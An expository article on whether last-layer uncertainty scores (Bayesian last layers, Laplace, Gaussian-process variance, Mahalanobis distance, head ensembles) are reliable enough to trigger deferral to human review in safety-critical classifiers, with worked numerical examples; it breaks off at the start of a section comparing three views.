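# Whether last-layer uncertainty estimates can be trusted to trigger deferral in safety-critical systems

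## What it means to defer on an uncertainty score

To defer is to pass a case to a human, a stronger model or a further check instead of acting on a machine-learning model's own answer. Systems usually decide when to defer using an uncertainty score, a number computed for each input that is supposed to be high where the model is likely to be wrong. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) credits the idea to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition. Researchers now call it selective prediction, where the model answers if its uncertainty score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise.

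Interest in deferral is strongest where mistakes have serious consequences and the model is hard to check beforehand. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) uses the example of a network that estimates from a camera image how far an aircraft is to one side of a runway and how far it has turned. Engineers certify conventional software partly by working through its possible execution paths. A neural network has too many intermediate values for this, often millions, and few of them mean anything on their own. So engineers also want checks that run while the system is in use, and one of the simplest is to compare an uncertainty score with a threshold.

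### Features, heads and cheap scores

A neural network is a stack of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer below and computes a new list. In an image classifier, the first layer receives pixel values, and the last layer before the output produces a vector of perhaps a thousand numbers, called features. The output layer does a comparatively simple calculation. It computes a weighted sum of the features for each class, and a function called softmax then turns these sums into positive numbers that add up to one, which people tend to read as probabilities. If nobody changes the earlier layers after training, the features are frozen, meaning the same input always gives the same vector.

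Frozen features are common because training a large network is expensive. A laboratory trains one network on a broad collection of data, and other people reuse it for many tasks by fitting a small output layer, or head, for each. *Uncertainty-Aware Foundation Models for Clinical Data* (2026), a typical case, advises that the pretrained network can stay frozen or be trained further, depending on how much data the new task has. When data are scarce, it says, training only the head and a light calibration layer is often worthwhile.

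The best-known ways of measuring uncertainty fit this arrangement badly. A deep ensemble consists of several separately trained networks whose disagreement serves as the score. The computing resources it needs grow in proportion to the number of networks, and *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (Turkoglu, Mühlematter et al., 2026) notes that this makes it impractical for the largest models. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times, switching off random units each time. This suits networks trained with dropout, but *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) notes that many pretrained robot-control models were not. *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (Bergna, Depeweg et al., 2026) adds that some methods change the frozen network's predictions, which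 is awkward if the network has already been tested.

A last-layer uncertainty estimate needs only the features the network already computes for its prediction and a summary of where the training data fell among those features, so it adds little computation. Its drawback is that it can't use any information the earlier layers have discarded. If two images produce the same features, they get the same score, however different the images are.

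### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness or noise in the task, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge. It illustrates the first with a coin toss and the second with a person who speaks no Swahili being asked whether "kichwa" means head or tail. The person should give each answer a probability of one half in both cases, but a dictionary would remove the uncertainty about the word, while the toss stays uncertain until the coin lands. In a trained network, epistemic uncertainty comes mostly from missing training data, and more data of the right sort would reduce it.

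The distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty may make no practical difference if a system must always answer, but Hüllermeier and Waegeman observe that it starts to matter once the system can refuse, wait or gather information. A Swahili speaker can take over a question about the meaning of a Swahili word, but nobody can usefully take over predicting a coin flip. Similarly, a radiologist may recognise a rare tumour that was missing from the training data, but will do no better than the network on a scan too blurred for anyone to read.

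The line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is blurry because it depends on which measurements are available. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measurement but can be separated once a second is added. A second scan can likewise resolve a case that was ambiguous on the first. Whether an uncertain case is worth deferring therefore depends partly on what information the reviewer can get that the model lacked.

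The last-layer scores described above are meant to capture epistemic uncertainty by measuring how well the training data cover a new input. The softmax output alone is a poor guide to that. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show photographs that an image classifier mislabeled as "typewriter keyboard" with 83% certainty and "stone wall" with 88% certainty.

### One case through the system

One example that *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) uses to motivate deferral is a scan that shows a tumour. The frozen layers turn the scan into a feature vector. The head computes an answer from that vector, say "benign" with a softmax value of 0.93, and a second, small calculation produces an uncertainty score from the same vector, say 0.31. The hospital has already chosen a threshold of 0.25, using scans whose correct diagnosis it knew. Because 0.31 is above the threshold, the system withholds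 its answer and a radiologist reads the scan. If the score had been 0.12, the system would have returned "benign" without anyone checking the scan.

Rabanser lists human experts, more powerful models and the collection of additional data as options for handling a deferred case. Many authors threshold a confidence score instead of an uncertainty score. The logic is the same, except that the system defers when the score falls below the threshold.

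Chow's rule sets the deferral threshold from the losses assigned to errors and deferrals. Suppose a wrong answer has a loss of 1, a correct answer has a loss of 0 and a deferral has a loss of *c*. If the model has probability *p* of being right, the expected loss from answering is 1 − *p*, so the system should answer whenever 1 − *p* is no greater than *c*. If the loss from a deferral is a twentieth of the loss from an error, the system answers when *p* is at least 95%. The rule requires *p* to be the actual probability of a correct answer and *c* to be a realistic measure of the loss from deferring. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) doubted that anyone could sensibly quantify the loss from disengaging a car's autopilot relative to the loss from a misclassification, and preferred to let the user specify an error rate.

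*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) formally states two ways of setting the task. The first is to fix the highest acceptable error rate and have the model answer as many cases as possible within it. The second is to fix the share of cases the model must answer and minimize the error rate. A regulator will tend to prefer the first, while a hospital with a fixed number of radiologists has little choice but to use the second.

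### Coverage, risk and 10,000 cases

Both ways rest on the same two quantities. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers itself. Selective risk is the error rate among those answers:

coverage = answered cases / all cases

selective risk = wrong answers / answered cases

Moving the threshold changes both risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the risk-coverage curve. These terms follow Geifman and El-Yaniv's definitions for deep networks, which *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) still uses for language models.

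The curve shows how much abstention lowers the error rate. Geifman and El-Yaniv trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and it got about 6.5% of the test images wrong. When it withheld its answer on the 21% it was least confident about, the error rate on the rest fell to 0.9%. The choice of score can also make a large difference. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, they compared the highest softmax value with a score from Monte Carlo dropout. When the model answered on 60% of the images, its error rate was 10% with the softmax score and more than 20% with the dropout score.

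Suppose a model would get 500 of 10,000 cases wrong, an error rate of 5%. The operator can review 1,000 cases, so the model defers the 1,000 with the highest uncertainty scores, which include 300 of the errors. It answers the other 9,000, a coverage of 90%, and gets 200 of them wrong, a selective risk of 2.2%.

By ordinary standards, this score is useful. Deferring 1,000 cases at random would have caught about 50 errors. Deferring by this score caught six times as many and more than halved the error rate among the cases the system answered. But if the safety target is an error rate of 0.1%, the same coverage allows only nine errors in 9,000 answers, so deferral would have to catch 491 of the 500 errors.

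| Choice of the 1,000 deferred cases | Errors caught | Errors left in 9,000 answers | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 50 | 450 | 5.0% |
| By the example score | 300 | 200 | 2.2% |
| By a score that just meets the target | 491 | 9 | 0.1% |
| By a perfect ranking | 500 | 0 | 0% |

The last row is the benchmark Rabanser and Papernot use, a hypothetical ranking that puts every error ahead of every correct answer. For a model that is right 95% of the time, such a ranking leaves no errors at any coverage up to 95%. They call the shortfall from this ideal the selective-classification gap, and in the example it is 2.2 percentage points. The ideal is unattainable where the right answer is partly random, because no score computed from the input can pick out every mistake in advance. The operator who wants 0.1% then has to improve the inputs or accept lower coverage.

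Lower coverage may not help either. If the score carries no further information about which of the 9,000 answered cases are wrong, deferring another 4,000 removes about 89 errors and leaves 111 in 5,000 answers. Reviewers then check five times as many cases, but the error rate among the unchecked answers is still 2.2%.

### What a single number hides

Papers often summarize a score's ranking ability with the AUROC. For error detection, this is the probability that the score ranks a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is no better than random and 1 is perfect. If the example score only splits the cases into a high group of 1,000 and a low group of 9,000, and ties count as half, its AUROC is 0.76. A score that splits them into groups of the same sizes but just meets the 0.1% target has an AUROC of 0.96.

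An AUROC of 0.96 does not guarantee that deferral will meet the target. A score that ranks 480 of the errors above every correct answer and the remaining 20 below every correct answer also has an AUROC of 0.96. After 1,000 deferrals, those 20 errors remain and make up 0.22% of the answers, more than twice the target. Deferring more cases raises the error rate, because it sends correct answers to review and leaves the 20 errors in. Meeting a safety target depends on these confident errors, but AUROC gives them very little weight because it averages over all pairs of cases.

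Calibration is a different property, and people easily confuse it with ranking. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence agrees with how often it is right: of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 80% should be correct. The standard measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) defines by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. Within each bin one takes the absolute difference between average confidence and actual accuracy, and then averages these differences, weighting each bin by its share of the predictions:

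ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

A bin that holds a tenth of the predictions, with average confidence 95% and accuracy 85%, contributes 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.01.

A model can have an ECE of zero and be useless for deferral. Valdenegro-Toro (2026) points out in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that constant confidence equal to the model's accuracy is perfectly calibrated. In the running example, that means assigning 95% to all 10,000 cases, which gives no reason to defer one rather than another. Assigning 70% to the 1,000 deferred cases and 97.8% to the rest is also calibrated, and it is informative, but it still leaves 200 errors among the cases that aren't deferred. Improving calibration often won't help, because, as Rabanser and Papernot show, a correction that stretches or squeezes the confidence scale without changing the order of cases defers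 the same cases at any given coverage.

Calibration matters for Chow's rule, which uses the stated probability as if it were the true one. An operator who only wants the riskiest 10% of cases reviewed does not need calibrated scores.

### When the data change

All of these figures describe a particular collection of cases. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a system receives in use and the data it was trained and tested on. It has two broad forms. In covariate shift, the classes stay the same but their appearance changes, as in Valdenegro-Toro's example of a classifier trained on photographs of dogs that then receives drawings of dogs. In semantic shift, the data includes new classes. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) gives the example of a system that encounters a bicycle but has no category for bicycles.

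Covariate shift and semantic shift call for different behaviour. A drawing of a dog (covariate shift) still has a correct label on the classifier's list, and the model may well find it, in which case deferring wastes a reviewer's time. A bicycle (semantic shift) has no correct label on the list, so any answer the model gives is wrong. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) therefore concludes that a model should make no prediction on new classes. For the tumour classifier, covariate shift might be a scan from a new scanner, and semantic shift a scan of an abscess rather than a tumour.

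### What "trustworthy enough" asks for

The claim that a score is trustworthy enough to trigger deferral combines several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

Deferring on an uncertainty score assumes, at a minimum, that the score ranks errors above correct answers well enough to reach the target at a coverage the operator can accept. Last-layer scores may not do this, because they measure how unfamiliar an input is, and a model also makes mistakes on familiar inputs when the case is ambiguous or when it has learned the wrong rule from plenty of data. Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss many of those errors.

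The threshold also has to hold on new data. The hospital chose 0.25 because, on its old scans, that sent a tenth of cases to review at an acceptable risk. A new scanner shifts the features. Four in ten scans might then score above 0.25, more than the radiologists can review, or badly degraded scans might score below it and go out without review. Rabanser warns of failures in both directions. The ranking of cases by uncertainty can also get worse. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective accuracy fell further below the perfect-ranking bound as image corruptions grew more severe. The usual statistical guarantees for thresholds assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones.

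Finally, whoever receives the deferred cases has to do better on them than the model would have done. Selective risk does not measure this, since it counts only the cases the model answers. In the running example, the model would have got 300 of the 1,000 deferred cases wrong. A reviewer who gets 100 wrong brings the system's total to 300 errors in 10,000, or 3%. A reviewer who gets 300 wrong spends time on the cases without reducing the total. If the 0.1% target applies to the system as a whole, it allows ten errors in 10,000 cases. A score that catches 491 of the model's 500 errors leaves nine in the cases the model answers, so the reviewer can make only one mistake in the 1,000 cases that the score rated most doubtful.

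## How uncertainty is computed from the last layer

For every method in this section, the user first runs the training data through the frozen network once and stores the resulting feature vectors with their labels. Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues (2020), in *On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification*, treat these pairs as a new, simpler training set. The methods differ in what they fit to the stored vectors.

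### Bayesian linear regression

Ordinary training produces a single set of output-layer weights. Usually many other sets would fit the training data nearly as well, but they can give different predictions for a new input. A Bayesian last layer uses a probability distribution over the output weights, with all earlier weights fixed. The uncertainty score is the spread of the predictions under that distribution.

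The calculation is exact when the output is a number, such as the aircraft's distance from the middle of the runway. Write φ for the feature vector of an input. The model is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise of variance σ²:

y = wᵀφ + noise

Before looking at any data, the user assumes that each weight comes from a Gaussian with mean zero and variance 1/λ. The number λ is the prior strength, and a large λ means that the weights are probably small. Once the training data are in, the distribution over the weights is again Gaussian, with covariance matrix

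S = (λI + ΦᵀΦ/σ²)⁻¹

Here Φ is the table of stored features, one row per training example, and I is the identity matrix. For a new input, the variance of the prediction is φᵀSφ + σ². In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) use a variance of this form to set the width of prediction intervals. They interpret the first term as epistemic uncertainty and the second as aleatoric.

Suppose there are only two features, λ and σ² are both 1, and all 99 training examples have the features (1, 0). Then ΦᵀΦ has 99 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Adding the identity matrix gives 100 and 1 on the diagonal, so S has 0.01 and 1 there. The epistemic variance is 0.01 for a new input at (1, 0) and 1 for a new input at (0, 1). The second weight keeps its prior variance because the second feature was zero in every training example.

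The formula for S does not include the training labels, so even if the 99 labels disagreed widely, the epistemic variance at (1, 0) would still be 0.01 unless the user raised σ² to reflect that.

Real features don't line up with the axes so neatly, but the arithmetic is the same after a rotation. Let uᵢ be the principal directions of the stored features (the eigenvectors of ΦᵀΦ), and let sᵢ be the sum of the squared training features along each direction. Then

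φᵀSφ = Σᵢ (uᵢᵀφ)² / (λ + sᵢ/σ²)

An input gets a high score if a large part of its feature vector points in directions that the training data hardly used.

The prior strength λ can change which inputs a system defers first. For example, with λ = 1, an input at (3, 0) has variance 0.09 and one at (0, 0.5) has variance 0.25, so the system would defer the second first. With λ = 10, the variances are 0.083 and 0.025, and the order reverses. When λ is very large, the score ranks inputs by the length of their feature vectors, regardless of the training data. Kim and colleagues choose λ by how well the model predicts held-out training examples. This is sensible for prediction intervals, but the ranking of unfamiliar inputs depends on poorly covered directions, where few held-out training examples lie.

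Epistemic variance also depends on the assumed noise. Kim and colleagues let the noise variance differ between inputs and divide each training example's contribution to ΦᵀΦ by that example's noise variance, so noisier examples constrain the weights less. If the noise variance at the 99 examples were 10 instead of 1, the epistemic variance at (1, 0) would be about 0.09 instead of 0.01.

Fitting S takes on the order of Nd² + d³ operations for N training examples and d features, and scoring one input then takes about d². With 1,000 features, scoring an input takes about a million multiplications, far fewer than a large network needs to produce the features. Calvo-Ordoñez, Plenk and colleagues (2026) give the same cost for the standard method in *Richer Bayesian Last Layers with Subsampled NTK Features*, where they try to improve the method because it ignores uncertainty in the earlier layers.

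### The Laplace approximation for classifiers

A classifier with two classes turns its weighted sum *m*, called the logit, into a probability with the function sigmoid(m) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The sigmoid makes the exact distribution over the weights intractable, so the Laplace approximation replaces it with a Gaussian centred on the trained weights. The Gaussian's spread depends on how sharply the loss curves there. If the loss rises steeply as a weight moves away from its trained value, the data constrain that weight tightly and the Gaussian is narrow in that direction. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) introduced a software library for the method, with the last-layer version as the default.

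1. Train the output layer in the usual way. Weight decay, the standard penalty on large weights, acts as the Gaussian prior with strength λ.
2. Compute the curvature matrix of the loss at the trained weights, H = λI + Σₙ pₙ(1 − pₙ)φₙφₙᵀ, where pₙ is the model's probability for training example *n*.
3. Use H⁻¹ as the covariance of the Gaussian over the weights.
4. For a new input, compute the logit m = wᵀφ and its variance v = φᵀH⁻¹φ.
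5. Average the sigmoid over this uncertain logit, using the approximation p ≈ sigmoid(m/√(1 + πv/8)).

The matrix H is the inverse of the regression covariance S, with 1/σ² replaced by pₙ(1 − pₙ). That factor is at most 0.25 and approaches zero as the model becomes confident about a training example. In the two-feature example, suppose all 99 examples at (1, 0) have the same label. Training with λ = 1 then gives a first weight of about 3.35 and a probability of 0.966 for each example. Together the examples add only 3.2 to the curvature, so *v* at (1, 0) is 0.24, compared with 0.01 in regression. At (0, 1) it is still 1, so the unfamiliar direction is only about four times as uncertain as the familiar one, rather than a hundred times as in regression.

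Steps 4 and 5 produce two numbers that a system could threshold, the variance *v* and the adjusted confidence *p*. For an input with logit m = 4, the adjusted confidence is 0.982 if v = 0.01 and 0.967 if v = 1. A rule that defers when *v* exceeds 0.5 sends only the second case to a reviewer. A rule that defers when confidence is below 0.9 defers neither, and *v* would have to reach about 5.9 before it deferred an input with this logit. The confidence rule does defer an input with m = 1 and v = 0.01, whose confidence is 0.73, while the variance rule does not.

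The same change to an input can make the variance rule more likely to defer and the confidence rule less likely to. Multiplying the feature vector of the input with m = 4 and v = 1 by ten raises the logit to 40, the variance to 100, and the adjusted confidence from 0.967 to 0.998. The system becomes more confident even though the input is now much further from the training data. Stating that a system uses last-layer Laplace therefore does not specify its deferral rule.

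The adjustment can also lower confidence a lot without changing the ranking much. Daxberger and colleagues measured average confidence on unfamiliar images for a network trained on CIFAR-10. It was 76% for the ordinary network, 69% with their default Laplace approximation and 56% with a variant they picked for robustness. The AUROC for telling unfamiliar images from familiar ones was 0.921, 0.922 and 0.924 respectively. An operator who defers a fixed share of cases would have gained almost nothing from the lower confidence.

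With more than two classes, each class's logit has its own variance v. The usual approximation divides each logit by its own factor √(1 + πv/8) and applies softmax to the results, ignoring correlations between classes. If the variances are unequal, this can change which class has the highest probability.

More classes also make the curvature matrix larger. With 1,000 features and 1,000 classes, the output layer has a million weights and the full matrix would have a trillion entries. The approximation that needs the least storage keeps only the diagonal. Daxberger and colleagues use KFAC by default, which approximates the matrix by combining one matrix over features with one over classes, reducing storage to about two million entries. They compared the diagonal, KFAC and full versions on a small image classifier, applying each to all the network's weights. Accuracy was between 89% and 90%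 for all three, but the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was 0.832, 0.836 and 0.876 respectively. The full version took about twice as long to make predictions. When the last layer is small enough for the full matrix, using it is probably worth the extra computation.

The prior strength also needs tuning here, and Daxberger and colleagues describe several methods. One maximizes the likelihood of held-out labels, but they cite earlier work in which this left the model overconfident about outliers. That work added a second objective that rewards low confidence on a set of unfamiliar inputs, so the user has to guess what kind of unfamiliar input the system will meet. The library's default instead maximizes the marginal likelihood, an estimate of how probable the training data are under the prior, and needs no held-out data.

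None of this requires much extra computation or memory. Daxberger and colleagues report that memory use rose from 11 to 12 megabytes for one network trained on CIFAR-10, while an ensemble of five networks used 55 megabytes.

### Variational Bayesian last layers

The Laplace approximation takes the trained weights as given and measures the curvature around them. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, instead make the distribution over the weights part of what training optimizes. The output layer stores a mean w̄ and a covariance S, and gradient descent adjusts both. For regression, the quantity to maximize is

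average over training data of [log N(y; w̄ᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀSφ/(2σ²)] − KL/N

Here N(y; w̄ᵀφ, σ²) is the Gaussian density of the observed label around the mean prediction. The first term of the formula rewards accurate predictions, and the second penalizes variance at the training inputs. The KL term, divided by the number of training examples N, measures how far the current distribution over weights is from the prior. Without the KL term, S would shrink to zero, because no other term favours keeping any uncertainty.

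If the features are frozen and the noise variance is fixed, the best S is exactly the matrix from Bayesian regression, so the two-feature example again gives 0.01 and 1. The variational method matters for classification, where no exact answer is available. Harrison and colleagues derive a similar objective that avoids random sampling during training, but its bound is looser. The method gives each class its own covariance matrix and ignores correlations between classes. Evaluating the layer takes about Cd² operations for C classes, or Cd if the matrices are diagonal.

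Harrison and colleagues also train the head and the features together, so the features are no longer frozen. Their "post-training" version keeps a trained network fixed and fits only the new head. They compared it with ordinary softmax and last-layer Laplace, using networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, or from the CIFAR set the network was not trained on.

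| Training data | Output layer | AUROC, house numbers | AUROC, other CIFAR set | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary softmax | 0.946 | 0.893 | 0.028 |
| CIFAR-10 | Last-layer Laplace | 0.965 | 0.898 | 0.010 |
| CIFAR-10 | Variational, post-training | 0.943 | 0.895 | 0.024 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary softmax | 0.799 | 0.795 | 0.107 |
| CIFAR-100 | Last-layer Laplace | 0.834 | 0.811 | 0.210 |
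| CIFAR-100 | Variational, post-training | 0.843 | 0.804 | 0.063 |

The gains over ordinary softmax are modest, at most 0.016 on the harder comparison between the two CIFAR sets. On CIFAR-100, Laplace improved the ranking, but its calibration error doubled. For the variational head, Harrison and colleagues ranked inputs by the highest softmax probability, so the figures measure adjusted confidence and not how well the variance φᵀSφ would have done by itself.

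The main choices are the priors on the weights and the noise, which Harrison and colleagues admit can be hard to set. The head is small enough to attach to a very large model, and they fitted it to features from OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion parameters, to classify film reviews as positive or negative. With few labelled reviews, it was better calibrated than an ordinary small network trained on the same features.

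### Gaussian-process variance

Bayesian regression can assign low variance to inputs unlike any in the training data. Since the variance is φᵀSφ, an input whose features are all zero has zero variance, even if no training example was near it. In the example, every training input was at (1, 0), but an input at (2, 0) has a variance of only 0.04. This variance is low because the training data determine the first weight well, which lets a linear model extrapolate along that direction. The network's real behaviour may not extrapolate as well.

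A Gaussian process replaces the linear model with a looser assumption, that inputs with nearby features have similar outputs. A function called the kernel measures the similarity. Keller, Bloße and colleagues (2026), in *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies*, attach such a score to a robot-control model and use the Gaussian kernel

k(z, z′) = exp(−‖z − z′‖²/(2ℓ²))

where *z* and *z′* are feature vectors after some rescaling and ℓ is the bandwidth, the distance over which similarity fades. The score for a new input is

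u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + ρI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Z stands for the stored training features, K for the matrix of similarities among them, and k(z, Z) for the similarities between the new input and each of them. The constant ρ, called the ridge, acts as the noise variance. The score is 1, the variance before any data, minus the variance explained by the training examples. If the kernel is zᵀz′/λ and k(z, z) replaces the leading 1, the same formula gives the regression variance φᵀSφ.

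The next table applies both kernels to the 99 training examples at (1, 0), with ℓ, ρ, λ and σ² all equal to 1.

| Features of the new input | Linear kernel (regression) | Gaussian kernel |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.64 |
| (2, 0) | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0.87 |
| (10, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |

The two scores agree at the training point but rarely elsewhere. If a system deferred every input scoring above 0.5, it would send (2, 0) and (0, 0) to a reviewer when using the Gaussian kernel but not when using regression.

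The bandwidth ℓ determines how much one close training example counts relative to many distant ones. Suppose 99 training examples are grouped together and one lies very far from them. Input A is 0.5 from the lone example, and input B is 1.5 from the group. With ℓ = 1, A scores 0.61 and B scores 0.90, so B goes to review first. With ℓ = 3, A scores 0.51 and B scores 0.23, so A goes first. If the bandwidth is much too small, nearly every new input scores close to 1 and the ranking is no longer useful. The ridge ρ also matters, because it determines how much a single example can lower the variance. At an isolated training example the score is ρ/(1 + ρ), which is 0.5 for ρ = 1 but about 0.001 for ρ = 0.001.

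Distances also depend on how the user scales the features. Keller and colleagues whiten them, rescaling them so that the training data vary equally in every direction. Suppose the training variance is 4 along one feature and 0.01 along another. After whitening, a deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.25 standard deviations along the first and 5 along the second. Whitening makes small but unusual changes easier to detect, but it also magnifies directions whose variance the user has estimated badly. Shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimated covariance with a multiple of the identity matrix. In the example, replacing a tenth of the covariance with the average variance cuts the second deviation from 5 standard deviations to about 1.1, which is no longer unusual.

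Keller and colleagues estimate the amount of shrinkage from the data. They set the bandwidth from typical distances between training examples, using a different rule for each of two feature sets, with ridges of 0.001 and 0.01. They chose these configurations after limited exploration, without systematically studying alternatives, so it is still unclear how much their rankings depend on the settings.

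Fitting the score doesn't require labels or gradient steps. Most of the computation goes into factorizing the N × N matrix K + ρI, which takes time that grows with the cube of N, the number of stored examples. Keller and colleagues did this in well under a second on a graphics processor with about 1,500 examples, and they also used about 10,000. With millions of examples, the user has to use a subset or a sparse approximation, and the choice of which examples to keep then also affects the scores.

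### Mahalanobis distance and feature density

A simpler approach drops the distribution over weights or functions and asks only how far an input lies from the training classes. The user computes the average feature vector μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how examples scatter around their own class averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

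min over c of (φ − μ_c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(φ − μ_c)

This score is the ordinary squared distance after whitening with Σ. Computing it takes one pass over the stored features and one matrix inversion. In the two-feature example, the score is undefined without shrinkage because 99 identical points have no scatter, so Σ has no inverse.

The formula for the Mahalanobis distance resembles the one for the regression variance, but the distance measures how atypical an input is and does not reflect how much data the model had to learn from. Ten times as many training examples of the same kind would cut the regression variance at (1, 0) from 0.01 to about 0.001 but leave the Mahalanobis distance much the same. An image at the centre of a class has a distance of zero whether the class has five training examples or five thousand.

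The Mahalanobis score also assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian with the same covariance. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, found that some networks strongly violate this assumption, and traced many of the score's failures to the length of the feature vectors. Images with short feature vectors got small distances whether they were familiar or not. One network with 87.1% accuracy on ImageNet accepted 58.2% of the unfamiliar images in a test set when the threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Another network, with 84.5% accuracy, accepted only 31.3%. Plain black or single-colour images often passed as familiar because they produce weak activations and therefore short vectors.

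Müller and Hein's remedy is to divide every feature vector by its length before computing the averages and the covariance. This consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet models. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) notes that the normalized score has no settings to tune. The choice of whether to normalize still matters, however. Another variant, the relative Mahalanobis distance, fits one more Gaussian to all the training data together and subtracts the distance to it. Its inventors designed it for unfamiliar inputs that closely resemble the training data.

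Feature density methods estimate how probable a feature vector is under the training data as a whole. A typical version fits a Gaussian to each class, weights it by the class's share of the training examples and adds up the densities. Giving each class its own covariance matrix can fit the data better than sharing one, but each matrix has about d²/2 parameters to estimate from that class's examples alone. Müller and Hein report that such mixtures have worked on small problems with changes to training, but that attempts to add them to networks already trained on ImageNet have so far failed.

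Harrison and colleagues had similar trouble with a variational version. On the frozen CIFAR-10 network, their class-Gaussian density reached an AUROC of 0.729 on house numbers and 0.661 on CIFAR-100, well below ordinary softmax. They explain that a head trained to predict labels need not learn the true density of the features. In a network they had trained jointly with such a head, re-estimating the covariances from the features, without changing the features themselves, raised the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 0.804 to 0.893.

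### Several output layers on one network

A last-layer ensemble applies the idea of a deep ensemble to the heads alone. It trains several heads on the same frozen features and scores an input's uncertainty by how much the heads disagree. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) gives the number of trainable parameters as (dC + C) × n for *n* linear heads, where *d* is the number of features and *C* the number of classes. With 1,000 features, ten classes and 32 heads, that is about 320,000 parameters.

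A common measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the prediction and the choice of head. Gillis and Spadon (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, compute it as

entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. The score is the entropy of the heads' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If every head gives two classes 50% each, both terms are 1 bit and the score is zero, because the heads all make the same ambiguous prediction. If half the heads give the first class 99% and the other half give it 1%, the average prediction is again 50%, so the first term is still 1 bit. Each head's own prediction has an entropy of only 0.08 bits, so the score is 0.92 bits.

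Brosse and colleagues tried two other scores, the standard deviation across heads of the chosen class's probability and the entropy of the heads' votes. In one example, the network misclassified a seal as a worm with an average confidence of 90%, but the heads' probabilities varied far more than for a correctly classified chimpanzee.

It is hard to make disagreement between the heads reflect uncertainty. On frozen features, the usual loss for a linear head with weight decay has a single minimum, so heads that start from different random weights all approach the same solution. Any remaining disagreement comes mainly from stopping training early, so training longer can make the uncertainty score worse.

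Brosse and colleagues produce different heads by saving copies of the weights as training continues, or by adding random noise to each update so that the weights move among plausible values. Other heads come from random resamples of the training data or from dropout in the last layer. *RewardUQ* (2026), which concerns models that score language models' answers, describes heads that are small neural networks, trained with a penalty that keeps each one close to its own random starting point.

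How the heads are trained can strongly affect the ranking. Gillis and Spadon found that 32 linear heads with different random starts had almost parallel weights. Penalizing parallel weights removed nearly all of that similarity but improved detection only slightly. On a network trained on half the classes of CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting images from the other half as unfamiliar rose from 0.746 to 0.771. Heads with different weights can still give much the same answers. Gillis and Spadon then added a layer to each head and penalized correlations between the heads' internal activations. On another frozen network, these heads reached an AUROC of 0.858 on unfamiliar images similar to the training data and 0.912 on very different ones. Without the penalty, the same two-layer heads scored no higher than 0.758 on either test.

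### A function of the features and nothing else

*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes last-layer ensembles as the extreme case of networks that share a trunk and then branch, since the members differ only in their output heads. The other scores depend on the shared trunk just as completely. Each can be written as

score(x) = g(φ(x))

where the network computes φ(x), and *g* is whatever the user has fitted, be it a covariance matrix, a kernel, a set of class averages or 32 heads.

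Suppose the network in the two-feature example maps a scan of an abscess to (1, 0), where all its training scans lie. Regression and the Gaussian process both assign the abscess scan a variance of 0.01. Changing the prior strength, bandwidth or shrinkage would change its score and the training scans' scores by the same amount. Gillis and Spadon note that Mahalanobis distance and last-layer disagreement both inherit this problem, known as feature collapse, from the underlying network. Keller and colleagues say their method assumes the network keeps unfamiliar observations apart from familiar ones, and that nothing in the network's training enforces this.

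## Three views of how far such a score can be trusted

Researchers agree on how to compute last-layer scores but not on how far an operator should trust them. Some think a distribution over the last layer's weights is enough. Others argue that no calculation on the features can make up for information lost in the earlier layers. A third group, whose approach grew out of selective prediction, requires only that the score rank errors as more uncertain than correct answers.

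### The last layer is enough

An ordinary classifier can grow more confident as its input becomes less like the training data. Many image classifiers use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. A network of these units divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each region its outputs, called logits, are linear functions of the input plus a constant. If an input x is multiplied by a growing number δ, δx eventually stays in one region, where each logit changes linearly with δ. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf proved in 2019 that the softmax confidence then approaches 100% for almost any starting input.

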